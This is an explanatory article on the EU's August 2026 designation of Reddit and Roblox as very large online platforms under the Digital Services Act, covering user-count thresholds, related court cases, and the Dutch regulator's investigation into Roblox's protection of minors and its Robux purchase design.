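# Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act

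## The announcement of 31 August 2026 and the law behind it

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, designated the American internet services Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU regulation that sets duties for online services. The status is for platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and it brings duties that smaller platforms do not have. Those duties will begin to apply to Reddit and Roblox around the turn of the year.

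Reddit is a discussion site where people post and comment in topic-based communities called subreddits, run mostly by volunteer moderators. On Roblox, users build games and virtual spaces, which the company calls experiences, for others to play. Roblox is the first game to become a very large online platform, according to *European Commission Designates Roblox as Very Large Online Platform (DSA)* (Kleffmann, 2026). In the same announcement, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine because it can search the web to answer users' queries. The announcement brought the number of designated services to 28, including YouTube, TikTok, Wikipedia and the clothing retailer Zalando.

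The European Commission's short notice that day, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, gives one ground for all three designations: the services had declared user numbers above the threshold. The notice also lists the risks that every very large service must assess, including illegal content, harm to minors and interference with elections. The list is not an accusation, and the Commission used the same words for a chatbot, a forum and a children's gaming service. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, spoke of "a higher standard of scrutiny and accountability" but did not accuse Reddit or Roblox of anything.

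### Why a forum and a game count as online platforms

To fall into the upper tier, a service must be large enough and must also be an online platform or online search engine as the DSA defines those terms. A film service that streams only titles it has licensed would therefore stay outside the tier, however many subscribers it had.

Article 3 of the regulation defines an online platform as a hosting service that, at its users' request, stores information they supply and spreads it to the public (Council of the European Union, 2022). "The public" means a potentially unlimited number of other people. A service does not count as an online platform if spreading information is only a minor, ancillary feature that cannot work without the main service, provided the company has not built it that way to escape the law.

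Reddit easily fits the definition of an online platform. In its full press release, the later text of *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission described it as a "discussion-based platform" whose users create and share content in topic-based communities. Roblox is a less obvious fit, since studios usually make and sell video games themselves. The Commission called it an "immersive gaming and creation platform" and noted that users "create, publish, and play games developed by other users". On this reasoning, Roblox qualifies because it makes one user's game available to everyone else. A studio that made every level itself would not be running an online platform, even if it had more players than Roblox. The exception for ancillary features would also be hard to apply to Roblox, because playing games built by other users is its main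 service.

Chat between two players is not what makes Roblox a platform, because a private message to one person is not dissemination to the public. But once a service qualifies as a platform, the duty to protect minors "on their service" has no exception for private features such as chat.

The Commission's detailed reasoning is not yet public. The Commission still marked both designation decisions as "not yet available" on its supervision page, which it updated on 6 November 2026.

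### The duties both companies already had

The DSA already applied to Reddit and Roblox before their designation in August 2026. Its general tier has applied to online platforms since February 2024, and the European Commission stated in its press release that both services were already subject to it. The best evidence is that the Dutch regulator opened an investigation of Roblox over the protection of minors on 30 January 2026, seven months before the designation, as Insurance Journal's *Dutch Regulator to Probe Roblox Over Risks to Minors* (2026) reported. Some of the coverage gave the impression that the DSA reached the two services only in August. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026), a Financial Times report, gave removing illegal content and protecting minors as examples of the "additional obligations" that designation brings, although both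 belong to the general tier.

The general duties start with illegal content. Article 16 requires a platform to give anyone an easy electronic way to report a specific item as illegal, but Article 8 rules out any general obligation to monitor what users post. A hosting service is not liable for what its users store as long as it does not know the content is illegal, and a sufficiently clear report counts as knowledge. The company must then act quickly to remove the item or block access to it, or it loses this protection. If it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, it must also promptly inform the police or judicial authorities (Article 18).

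A second group of rules protects users whose posts or accounts are restricted. Under Article 17 the company must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons, whether it has removed or demoted a post, suspended payments or closed an account. It must identify the law or contract term it relied on and disclose any automated tools it used to reach the decision. The user then has at least six months to complain to the company free of charge, and the company may not decide the complaint using software alone. After that the user can go to court or to a certified dispute-settlement body, whose decisions do not bind the parties. People who reported an item on which the company took no action have the same options.

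Platforms must also be open about advertising and ranking. Article 26 requires each advertisement to be labelled and to show who is behind it, who paid for it if that is someone else, and the main criteria used to target the user. Advertisers may not target people through profiles built on sensitive data such as health or religion. Article 27 covers recommender systems, the software that selects or ranks what a user sees. The terms and conditions must explain in plain language the main factors these systems use and why some weigh more than others. Article 25 bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. The company must also publish a report on its content moderation at least once a year and, every six months, its number of EU users, the figure that led to these designations.

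Article 28, on minors, is the provision that matters most for the two companies. Its first paragraph requires every platform accessible to minors to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to secure "a high level of privacy, safety, and security" for them. The article does not specify those measures, but the Commission may issue guidelines. The second paragraph bans platforms from showing a user advertisements based on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict a person's interests or behaviour, when they are "aware with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor.

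Under the third paragraph, complying with Article 28 does not oblige a platform to process additional personal data to find out whether a user is a minor. The first paragraph still applies to any platform that minors can reach, whether or not the company has identified them, so not knowing a user's age is at most a defence on advertising. A platform can meet the first paragraph by making its default settings safe for everyone or by checking ages, and Article 28 leaves that choice to the company.

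### The upper tier and its supervisors

Designation adds a second layer of duties, in Articles 33 to 43, to those described above. Steve Peers, a law professor at Royal Holloway, University of London, describes risk assessment as the starting point. The company must examine the systemic risks that its service creates in the EU, meaning the kinds of harm listed in Article 34, and then reduce them. It must also undergo independent audits, give researchers access to data and pay the Commission an annual fee. These duties extend to the design of the whole service, while the general duties mostly concern whether a company handled a report, a removal or an advertisement properly.

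Designation also brings in a new supervisor. For an ordinary platform, the authorities of one member state enforce the rules, led by its Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority responsible for the DSA. That state is where the company has its main EU establishment or, if it has none, where it has appointed a legal representative. For both Reddit and Roblox, it is the Netherlands. Reddit has a Dutch company, Reddit Netherlands B.V. Roblox has no EU establishment on the Commission's list, only a legal representative in the Netherlands. The representative must have the powers and resources to deal with the authorities, who can hold it liable if Roblox breaks the rules. The coordinator for both companies is therefore the Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), which is investigating Roblox.

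Under Article 56, only the Commission can enforce the extra duties placed on very large platforms. Either the Commission or the ACM can enforce the general duties, including Article 28, but the ACM can act only if the Commission has not opened proceedings over the same infringement. The regulation's preamble suggests a rough split, with the Commission handling systemic or cross-border problems and the national authority handling individual ones. The Dutch investigation of Roblox concerns a general duty, so the designation does not by itself end it, but the Commission could now displace it by opening its own case.

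The maximum fine for breaching the DSA remains 6 per cent of a company's annual worldwide turnover after designation, whether a national authority or the Commission imposes it. Designation gives the company more duties and allows the Commission to take action against it.

### Two errors in the early reports

Anyone who looks up the announcement will find three different deadlines and two different national supervisors.

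MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026), a summary of the official statement timed at 10:02 GMT on the day of the announcement, gave the deadline as the end of November. Xinhua's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under additional regulatory requirements* (2026) gave the same deadline, but in the same sentence gave the companies four months. Four months from 31 August is the end of December, the date The Irish Times printed. The Commission's own notice gives the deadline as "four months, i.e. by January 2027". Two news services working separately from the same official statement are unlikely to have made the same arithmetic mistake, so the November date probably came from the Commission's first text.

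November is wrong. The other two dates are nearly the same, because under Article 33 the four months run from the day the Commission notifies the company, and the Commission's public pages give the date of designation but not of notification. If both companies received their notices on 31 August, the period ends on 31 December; a notice that arrived a few days later would move the end into January.

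The confusion over Reddit's supervisor began with the Commission. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) compared the official documents on the day and found that the press release assigned Reddit to Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator and Digital Services Coordinator, while the supervision page listed the Netherlands. Law Society Gazette's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026) repeated the Irish version. So did CADE's *EU classifies ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox as very large online services*, although it already had the January deadline, which suggests that the Commission corrected the date before the supervisor. The later text of the press release names the ACM for both platforms, which still matches the supervision page.

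The mix-up plausibly arose because Reddit used to answer to the Irish regulator under a different law. At the end of 2023, Coimisiún na Meán designated Reddit a video-sharing platform under Irish broadcasting rules. Reddit challenged this in the Irish High Court and lost in June 2024 (Munch, 2025, *Irish media commission de-designates Reddit as a video-sharing platform service*). A Dutch company then took over providing Reddit to users in the EU. Coimisiún na Meán withdrew the designation on 22 May 2025 because Reddit's provider was no longer under Irish jurisdiction (*Revocation of Designation Notice*, 2025). None of this was a decision under the DSA, but it is consistent with the Dutch establishment on the Commission's list, and someone drafting a press release from an older file could easily have written Ireland.

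The correction affects where users' complaints can be sent. A person in any member state can complain about a breach of the DSA to that state's coordinator, which can pass the complaint to the coordinator responsible for the company. For both Reddit and Roblox, that is the ACM.

### What the companies said

In response to the designation, Roblox told the Financial Times that it was "proud to be the first gaming platform to reach this milestone", that safety was "foundational to everything we do", and that it looked forward to continuing its engagement with the Commission. Reddit said it was "committed to complying with the EU Digital Services Act". Roblox had used almost the same words in early February, when Insurance Journal quoted its spokesperson on the Dutch investigation. Neither company disputed its new status in these statements, and neither announced any change to its service in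 response. Amazon, Zalando and several pornography sites went to court over their designations, as Peers records.

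## Why the two platforms were designated: user numbers

The Commission designated Reddit and Roblox because of their user numbers, not because of any particular risk. The threshold of 45 million users in Article 33 of the DSA applies regardless of how dangerous a service is. The risks listed in the announcement come from the DSA itself and apply to every designated service.

User numbers, not risk, determine which platforms are designated. As the General Court of the European Union noted in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), the Commission has to designate any online platform that reaches the threshold. It cannot exempt a large service because it seems harmless, or designate a smaller one because it seems dangerous. Slaughter and May (2026), a London law firm, concluded that under the DSA "reach and risk matter more than platform type", but risk matters later, when a designated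 company has to assess it. Officials in Brussels may well have worried about children on Roblox, but its user numbers would have led to the designation anyway.

The two decisions were still unpublished in November. They could show how the Commission checked the companies' figures, but publication may take a long time. The supervision page still lists the decision on Temu, an online marketplace, as unavailable more than two years after the Commission adopted it.

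### From a published figure to a decision

Designation starts with the user figure that platforms have had to publish every six months under Article 24 since 17 February 2023. Roblox publishes its figure on its DSA help page. The Commission and the national authorities can ask how a company calculated its figure, and the Commission can also rely on other information. A company therefore cannot avoid designation simply by publishing a low figure. For Pornhub, the supervision page lists only "above 45" million, with a note that the Commission determined this itself.

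The threshold represents a tenth of the EU's population. The European Commission must adjust it if the population changes by at least 5 per cent from its 2020 level. By the time of the Commission's *Report on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), the population had grown by 2.7 million, well under 1 per cent.

Amazon's designation in 2023 shows how the process works. On 17 February the company reported that its store had more than 45 million users. Five days later the Commission told Amazon that it provisionally considered the store to qualify, and informed Luxembourg, where Amazon has its EU base. Luxembourg did not object. Amazon sent its comments on 15 March and did not dispute that it met the requirements. The Commission designated the store on 25 April, less than ten weeks after Amazon published the figure.

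### Who counts as a user

Under recital 77 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), an "active recipient of the service" is anyone who engages with a platform at least once in the period, even if they only see or hear what others have posted. They don't have to click, comment, buy anything or open an account. A child who plays on Roblox every afternoon and an adult who reads a single Reddit thread each add one to the platform's monthly count.

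Logged-out readers matter a great deal for Reddit because anyone can read most of the site without registering. Measures of logged-in and logged-out use can differ widely. For LinkedIn, the supervision page lists 45.2 million logged-in users and, separately, 132.5 million logged-out site visits. These figures cannot be added together because the second counts visits, not people. For Reddit, the page gives a single figure and does not indicate how many of those people had accounts.

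Search engines complicate the count further. The recital excludes incidental use through a search engine's links or index, so a person who sees only a snippet of a Reddit thread in search results does not count. The recital is less clear about someone who follows the link, reads one answer and leaves, but that person probably counts, since Reddit has shown them content posted by its users.

Duplicates inflate the user figures. Under the recital, a person who uses both the website and the app should count once "where possible", but companies need not track individuals to ensure this. A logged-out reader with a phone and a laptop can easily be counted as two people, and so can a player with two accounts. Companies may exclude bots if they can do so without further tracking, but they do not have to. Other errors lower the figures, such as when two siblings play on one account.

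The count also depends on which parts of a service qualify as an online platform. WhatsApp became a very large online platform in January 2026 based on the 51.7 million users of Channels, its broadcasting feature (PPC Land, 2026). Use of its private messaging did not count. Roblox and Reddit have less room to exclude users on this basis, because nearly everything a visitor plays or reads there comes from other users.

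The Commission does not endorse any of these calculations. In a note on its supervision page, it describes the figures as reported by the providers, "without prejudice to the assessment by the Commission of the methodology".

### When Reddit and Roblox crossed the line

Roblox declared an average of 48 million monthly users in early 2026, according to WN Hub (2026), a games-industry site. On 2 March, *Roblox may be designated by European Commission* (Newman, 2026) reported that the company might soon become a very large online platform, and Digital Watch's *EU considers placing Roblox under strict Digital Services Act rules* described the Commission as analysing the number. The figure was a six-month average, and other companies' February disclosures covered July to December 2025, so Roblox probably passed the threshold for designation in the second half of 2025, if not earlier.

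The designation took until the end of August, far longer than Amazon's. A month earlier, Bloomberg reported, citing an unnamed person, that the Commission would designate ChatGPT and Roblox as soon as August (republished in The Straits Times as *ChatGPT, Roblox to fall under strictest EU rules for platforms*, 2026). The Commission was more careful in public. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told Reuters that a designation was "definitely possible" and could "come sooner or later" (Stan, *ChatGPT, Roblox set for the EU's strictest platform rules*, 2026). The Commission designated both services a few hours before August ended.

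By then Roblox's user number had fallen by about 3 per cent from the figure that prompted the reports. The supervision page lists 46.6 million, presumably the next half-yearly figure.

Neither of the July reports mentioned Reddit, and it is much harder to establish when it crossed the threshold. The Commission's page gives only the latest figure, 57.2 million, which is 27 per cent above the threshold of 45 million. The Commission had left Reddit out of every earlier round of designations, probably because Reddit first declared a figure above the threshold in 2026. The Commission had a reason to hesitate over ChatGPT, because lawyers disagreed over whether a chatbot could be a search engine, but there was no comparable doubt about a discussion forum. The published record does not show whether Reddit's European audience had grown quickly or Reddit had changed how it counted users, for instance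 by including more of its logged-out readers.

### Roblox's narrow margin and the way out

Roblox is 1.6 million users above the threshold, so losing about 3.4 per cent of its users would take it below. Reddit would have to lose more than a fifth. PPC Land calls Roblox's margin the thinnest of any designated service except XNXX, a pornography site listed at exactly 45 million, although LinkedIn's would be thinner than Roblox's if only logged-in users counted.

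The margin is so small that the counting method could decide whether Roblox meets the threshold. If one in every 29 of its declared users were a second account of somebody already counted, the true number would be just under 45 million. There is no evidence of this. Roblox published a number above the threshold even though it had good reason to remove any duplicates it could find.

The European Commission says it ends a designation only when a service has stayed below 45 million users for a full year, which means at least two consecutive half-yearly figures. The extra duties then continue for another four months. Even if Roblox's numbers had dropped below 45 million the day after its designation, the duties would apply until about the end of 2027, so it would still have to complete its first risk assessment.

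By November 2025, when the Commission published its review of Article 33, only Stripchat, a pornographic live-streaming site, had left the tier. The Commission designated it in December 2023 and ended the designation on 27 May 2025. Leaving the tier does not necessarily close a case. The Commission opened proceedings against Stripchat on the day it ended the designation, and in March 2026, six months after the extra duties ended, it issued preliminary findings, a provisional statement that a company appears to have broken the DSA.

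### Zalando and Amazon in court

The online shops Zalando and Amazon have both brought cases over Article 33 before the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts. Zalando disputed its user count, while Amazon accepted its count but challenged the threshold.

Zalando sells its own stock and lets other sellers offer goods on the same site. Only hosting other sellers makes it an online platform, as the Court of Justice of the European Union explained in *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025). Zalando estimated the audience for those sellers' goods at about 30 million, based on the value of their sales. The Commission counted all of the site's visitors, more than 83 million.

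On 3 September 2025 the General Court sided with the Commission against Zalando. For some products, Zalando showed the same page whoever the seller was, and shoppers learned the seller's name only after choosing a size. Zalando could not tell which users had seen its partners' information, so the Commission could treat all of them as having seen it. A company that mixes its own content with other people's therefore risks having all its users counted unless it can tell which of them saw the other people's content.

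Zalando's chief executive, Robert Gentz, complained that the Commission judged his company on "visitors" and others on "users", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The distinction is weak in law, because a visitor who sees other people's content is a user. But the complaint has some merit in practice as long as each company chooses its own way of counting.

Zalando appealed on 13 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*. It argues, among other things, that the judges wrongly presumed exposure and reversed the burden of proof (MLex, *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal*, 2026). A win on those points would help other companies that mix their own goods or content with third-party material, but it would do little for Reddit or Roblox.

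Amazon challenged Article 33 itself, arguing that it breached the company's rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including the freedom to conduct a business, because marketplaces do not create systemic risks. It drew on the term's meaning in finance, where a systemic risk is one that spreads from one bank to the next. Amazon said marketplaces do not depend on each other in this way, so they do not form a system.

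The General Court rejected this on 19 November 2025. It held that a risk is systemic under the DSA when it could affect a significant part of the EU's population, whether or not it can spread between companies. EU Law Analysis (2026), an academic blog, agrees that the judgment moves away from a narrow model of contagion, but disputes the stronger claim that financial thinking about systemic risk has become irrelevant to the DSA. Either way, the Court's definition ties systemic risk closely to reach, which makes a reach-based threshold much easier to defend.

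The Court accepted that the extra duties interfere with the freedom to conduct a business, since they can be costly and can force a company to reorganise, but found that consumer protection justified the interference. It applied a lenient standard. EU lawmakers have wide discretion in this field, so judges step in only if a measure is "manifestly inappropriate" to its aim. The ruling therefore establishes that 45 million users is a lawful criterion, but does not show that it is the best one.

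Amazon and the Commission have both appealed. *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations* (Tar, 2026) reports that Amazon wants the designation overturned. According to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026), the Commission objects that the judges should not have let Amazon use its designation to challenge the underlying law. The Commission's appeal may matter more for Reddit and Roblox, because Amazon challenged Article 33 only as it applies to marketplaces, while a ruling for the Commission could make it harder for any designated company to contest the extra duties this way. Amazon and Zalando both remained on the Commission's list in November 2026.

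### Size as a stand-in for risk

The argument for designating platforms by size starts from the fact that the same fault harms more people on a larger platform. If a fault in a recommender system harms one user in 10,000, it harms 100 people on a platform with a million users and 4,500 on one at the threshold of 45 million. Lawmakers relied on this kind of reasoning in recital 76 of the DSA, which says that the risks on a platform with such reach "may have a disproportionate impact in the Union".

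User numbers are also a more practical test. When it drafted the law, the Commission considered criteria that took account of a platform's effect on society and the economy, but dropped them because judging each platform separately would have been slower, more expensive and less predictable. Speed matters because platforms can grow quickly. Temu opened its marketplace in the EU in April 2023, was designated 13 months later and reported about 93.7 million users in October 2024. A dispute over how dangerous it was could have taken longer than it took Temu to grow that large.

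Critics answer that counting users catches the wrong services. Amazon told the General Court that illegal products appear mainly on small marketplaces, social networks and the darknet, because large shops have reputations to protect. It considered it paradoxical to put the heaviest duties on the safer companies. Wikipedia is perhaps a better example than Amazon, because it is a non-profit encyclopedia without advertising, yet its 151.1 million users put it in the same tier as TikTok and X.

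The Court replied that good conduct so far does not rule out problems later. As long as a marketplace has 45 million users, a lapse in its checks could expose a large part of the population to illegal goods. This is a sound reason to watch large platforms, but it does not answer the complaint that smaller ones may be worse, or explain why a large platform should have no chance to prove itself safe. Amazon had suggested a system that would give platforms that chance, modelled on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology companies, under which size creates only a presumption that a company can try to rebut. The Court said that Amazon's alternatives would delay the duties and use up resources that the Commission needs for enforcement. They probably would, but without them some fairly safe services pay for audits they may not need.

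The other half of the objection concerns services that are not designated. Discord, a chat service popular with people who play games, is an obvious comparison for Roblox. It said its EU audience for the second half of 2025 was "well below 45 million", counting only the parts of its service that may qualify as an online platform. The DSA therefore does not require Discord to assess systemic risks or pay for an independent audit, regardless of the dangers to its younger users. Airbnb, the home-rental site, reported 38.8 million users in 2023, according to husovec.eu's *DSA MAU Second Disclosure Aug2023* (2023), a collection of company disclosures.

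Amazon argued that a platform could reach most of the people in one small member state and influence its elections without coming near 45 million users. The Court replied that such a platform is less likely to create risks for the EU as a whole. A similar problem arises with age, which the Court had no reason to discuss. A service used almost entirely by children would have to reach a far larger share of its potential users to meet the threshold than one used by people of all ages. A daily player also counts the same as someone who visits once a month.

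A threshold based on user numbers leaves small but dangerous services outside the stricter rules for very large platforms. The best defence of it is that nearly all smaller platforms still have general duties, which were enough for the Dutch regulator to investigate Roblox before its designation. But under those duties a regulator mostly has to find problems itself, while very large platforms must look for them in advance and let auditors and researchers check the results.

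The Commission's November 2025 review concluded that the threshold was "well calibrated". The Commission was assessing a system it runs, and it based this conclusion on services the threshold had caught, with Temu and the fashion retailer Shein as its main examples. It did not examine any service the threshold had missed. Its next evaluation of the DSA is due by 17 November 2027.

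## Roblox: the Dutch investigation into the protection of minors

The ACM is investigating whether Roblox does enough to protect children, as Article 28 requires.

### How Roblox works

Roblox is free to use. Some of the users who build its experiences are businesses, such as Uplift Games, the studio that makes the popular experience *Adopt Me!*. Roblox supplies the features that experiences share, including accounts, chat and a currency called Robux. Players buy Robux with real money and exchange them for virtual items inside an experience.

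Golunova (2026), in *The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets launches an investigation into Roblox*, put Roblox's worldwide audience at about 150 million people a day, most of them children, but gave no breakdown by age. Roblox's EU user figure has no age breakdown either, so the published numbers do not show how many minors in the EU use Roblox. The exact share hardly matters for Article 28, because a platform is "accessible to minors" if its terms let minors use it, if it is aimed at them or mostly used by them, or if the company otherwise knows that some of its users are minors.

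### The case the ACM opened

According to its annual report, *Digital Services Act Jaarverslag 2025*, the ACM has had full powers to enforce the DSA only since 4 February 2025. During 2025 it sent Roblox a request for information about how the platform protects minors. Such preliminary inquiries can end without a case, but after studying the answers, the ACM found enough reason to investigate a possible breach and announced a formal investigation on 30 January 2026.

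The ACM named three concerns in its announcement: minors may come across violent or explicit experiences, people with bad intentions may contact them through the platform, and misleading design may push users into buying things. It attributed these concerns to news coverage and reports it had received. They are reasons for the investigation, not findings. The investigation covers risks to minors throughout the EU, although a national authority is running it.

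The ACM has not published how many of the reports concerned Roblox. It received 727 complaints about possible DSA breaches in 2025, up from 256 the year before, and passed 316 of them to coordinators in other countries. It used the remaining 411 for investigations, internal analysis and setting priorities, but its annual report does not break them down by company.

Complaints can also reach the ACM through other countries' coordinators. Coimisiún na Meán welcomed the investigation and reminded people in Ireland of this route, according to PRII's *Coimisiún na Meán Highlights New ACM Investigation into Roblox* (2026). The notice gives no number of complaints, so it is not evidence that Irish complaints helped start the case or have since become part of it.

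Because Article 28 requires "appropriate and proportionate measures", the ACM has to judge Roblox's precautions as a whole. A single violent game that the moderators missed would not be enough to prove a breach. Having many safety features would be a weak defence if they did little in practice.

The Dutch data protection authority, not the ACM, enforces Article 28's ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling. It also enforces the duty to explain recommender systems. The ACM can still examine whether Roblox's recommendations lead children to unsuitable experiences, because that is a safety question.

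The ACM expected the investigation to take about 12 months, until the end of January 2027, but this is not a legal deadline. The ACM may conclude that Roblox complies with the rules. If it finds a breach, it can issue a binding instruction, impose a fine or make an order subject to periodic payments, under which the company owes money for as long as it fails to comply. An instruction or an order could matter more to children on the platform than a fine, because either could force Roblox to change how the service works.

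No news of the investigation has emerged since the designation in August. The ACM does not comment on open cases, and by early December 2026 it had announced no findings, penalty or decision to close the case.

### The Commission's guidelines on minors

The best guide to what Article 28 requires is the European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025), adopted in July of that year. The Commission has bound itself to apply them when it judges whether a platform complies with Article 28, while national authorities such as the ACM "may also draw inspiration" from them. They are voluntary for platforms, so a company that ignores them has not automatically broken the law, but following them in full does not guarantee compliance either. 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights organisation, had campaigned for strong guidelines, and its *Analysis of the Guidelines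 to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025) agrees that they create no new obligations. Only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of Article 28.

The Commission wants each platform to start with a risk review. The platform should assess how likely minors are to use it, what harm they could suffer there and how severe it would be, and then rate the risk, for example as low, medium or high. The company should list the protections it already has, add any that are missing and decide how to measure whether they work. It should repeat the review at least once a year and whenever it significantly changes the platform. It should also give the review to its regulators and publish the outcome.

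Under the guidelines, the review has to cover risks from other users' actions as well as from the platform's own features, so Roblox could not dismiss a violent experience because another user made it. The Commission also recommends a precautionary approach, in which a company acts on a reasonable indication that a feature endangers children until there is evidence that the feature is harmless. Much of the public evidence about Roblox consists of such indications. If the ACM adopts this approach, it can ask what Roblox did about them without first having statistics on harm.

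The guidelines also give Roblox a possible defence. Whether a measure is proportionate depends on the platform's size, reach, type of service and users, and the company must consider children's rights to participate, express themselves and find information. Barring children from all user-built experiences would be safe, but it would remove most of what they go to Roblox for.

### Violent and sexual experiences

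Roblox depends on checks, labels and reports to find out what its users have built, whereas a studio that makes all its own games knows what is in them before any child plays.

The public evidence that such experiences reach children is consistent but thin. *Dutch consumer watchdog launches probe into Roblox and children* (DutchNews, 2026) reports that Roblox has made headlines in recent years after users, most of them children, encountered games featuring sex and violence. Golunova reports that the Dutch interior ministry began a children's rights impact assessment of Roblox in October 2025, after NOS Jeugdjournaal, a Dutch children's news programme, raised questions about such games. This kind of assessment is a structured study of how a service affects children, and the Commission's guidelines recommend the ministry's form for it as one tool for a risk review. The ministry had not finished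 the assessment when the ACM opened its case.

None of this establishes how common the problem is. A news report can show that a child found a sexual game, but not how many other children did, how long the game stayed online or whether Roblox had labelled it as unsuitable for them. The case against Roblox is also much stronger if its own recommendations led the child to the game than if the child followed a link from a friend. Roblox has most of this information, and the ACM can demand it.

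Golunova notes that Roblox also faces legal scrutiny in Spain, France, the United States and Australia. The concern is widespread, but the scrutiny elsewhere adds little to the evidence because several authorities may be reacting to the same reports.

Roblox's best argument is probably that no platform open to user-built games can catch every bad one. The ban on general monitoring obligations in Article 8 partly supports this. But Article 28 can require precautions that do not depend on monitoring all content. For example, a platform could keep new games away from younger players until somebody has rated them, or stop recommending to children games that have few ratings. The ACM has to establish which such precautions Roblox had and how well they worked.

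The Commission considers age limits an effective way to keep children away from unsuitable content, provided the platform can tell how old its users are. It also says age checks cannot replace the other measures it recommends. Even a perfect age check would not protect a ten-year-old if the platform had wrongly labelled a violent experience as suitable for ten-year-olds.

### Robux and the pressure to buy

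The evidence on purchases is more specific, because the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) has documented what players see. It tested five games on an Android phone between 23 July and 23 September 2024, the one on Roblox being *Adopt Me!*, and published the results in *Unfair practices and manipulative designs in online games and on gaming platforms* (2025).

A small purchase icon stayed in the corner of the screen during play. The button to buy an item read "Jetzt kaufen" ("Buy now") and showed no price. Players who did not have enough Robux learned this only after pressing it. Roblox then offered them the currency and the item in a single purchase, but sold Robux only in fixed packs of 40, 80, 400, 800, 1,700 and so on.

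One item in the test cost 89 Robux. A player with no Robux who wanted to buy a single pack would need the 400 pack, which would leave 311 over. Buying the 40 and 80 packs together would still leave 31. The federation objects that leftover currency encourages players to buy again, and that prices in Robux hide what an item costs in euros. All five games in the test, including Roblox, gave at least some prices only in their own currency.

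The test is good evidence of how the screens looked in 2024. It covered only one experience on Roblox, and the company may have changed the design since. Uplift Games may have been responsible for the missing price, but the packs were Roblox's, so players of other experiences would have faced the same choice. The federation did not measure whether the design made children spend more. Its claim that children are especially easy to manipulate is plausible, but the test did not examine it.

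After the test, vzbv sent legal warnings to all five companies. According to the trade magazine GamesMarket, four of them signed declarations promising to stop the practices, and the federation sued Roblox. The annex to the claim, Verbraucherzentrale's *Anlage zur Klage gegen Roblox Corporation* (2025), lists the practices the federation wants the court to forbid, including the missing prices in *Adopt Me!* and the pop-up that offers more Robux than a player needs. It also covers the packs costing between €23.99 and €239.99, which Roblox highlighted in colour and advertised with a bonus item, without stating whether the price included VAT. The federation also objects that Roblox made no particular effort to explain its terms of use to minors.

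The last part of the claim challenges Roblox's terms. The disputed clause reserves all rights in Robux to Roblox, lets it change or withdraw a player's licence to use them without notice, payment or liability, and guarantees nothing about their value. Leftover Robux are therefore a worse deal than they first appear, because a player who has paid for them has no assurance of being able to use them later. No judgment in the case is known.

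In September 2024 the European consumer organisation BEUC and 22 other groups from 17 countries also complained to the Consumer Protection Cooperation (CPC) Network, which links the national authorities that enforce EU consumer law. The complaint, BEUC's *CPC external alert about unfair commercial practices in the video games sector* (2024), covered seven game companies, including Roblox Corporation. In March 2025 the network published principles for in-game currencies, under which games should show prices in real money, should not push players to buy more currency than they need, and should tell them about their right to withdraw from a purchase within 14 days, including for unused currency. The *Adopt Me!* screens that vzbv recorded would have broken at least the first two principles.

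On 30 September 2026 the network went further and opened investigations into nine companies, including the makers of Minecraft and Candy Crush Saga, alongside a separate action against Activision Blizzard. The Brussels Times' *EU probes gaming firms as concerns mount over virtual currency practices* (2026) does not name Roblox, or Electronic Arts and Epic Games, two other companies from BEUC's complaint. The omission does not mean that the network has cleared Roblox, and the ACM's existing case may or may not be the reason for it. According to Nieuws.nl's *Toezichthouders onderzoeken gamebedrijven om in-game-aankopen* (2026), the ACM is also taking part in the new action, so it is examining much the same sales methods under two different laws.

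The games industry disputes the legal basis of the principles. Its trade bodies argue that in-game currencies are not "digital representations of value", citing a ruling by the EU's top court on the currency in the game RuneScape. Mobilegamer.biz's *Video Games Europe hits back at EU watchdog* (2026) reported that they have offered clearer prices in real money, refunds within 48 hours for unused packs, and repayment when a minor buys something without permission. But they would carry out these commitments only once the authorities had dealt with the legal uncertainty. The refund offer would not help the player with 311 Robux left, who has already used part of the pack.

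The ACM's case under Article 28 faces a different difficulty, because the article protects minors' privacy, safety and security but does not mention their money. The Commission reads it broadly, and its guidelines include "risks as consumers" among the dangers that platforms should address, along with exploitative practices in gambling and gaming. That reading is reasonable, especially where a design encourages children to play or spend compulsively, but Roblox could challenge it in court. The argument is weaker when a confusing price costs a child a few euros. Consumer law covers that more directly, and EU rules already prohibit advertisements that directly urge children to buy.

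### Roblox's reply

Roblox told DutchNews that it had been in contact with the ACM for several months and that complying with European law was "one of its highest priorities". In Van Campenhout's Reuters report, the company promised to give the ACM more information about its "many policies and safeguards" for minors. Both times it cited age checks for chat, which it had announced in November 2025 to limit communication between adults and children.

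These checks address the risk of adults contacting children. They do not by themselves remove violent experiences or display prices on buttons, so Roblox's reply leaves the other two concerns largely unanswered, though the company may have given the ACM a fuller answer in private. Roblox also has parental controls, which could help with both content and spending, but they protect only children whose parents use them, and Golunova considers the effectiveness of Roblox's safeguards questionable.

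### What designation does to the Dutch case

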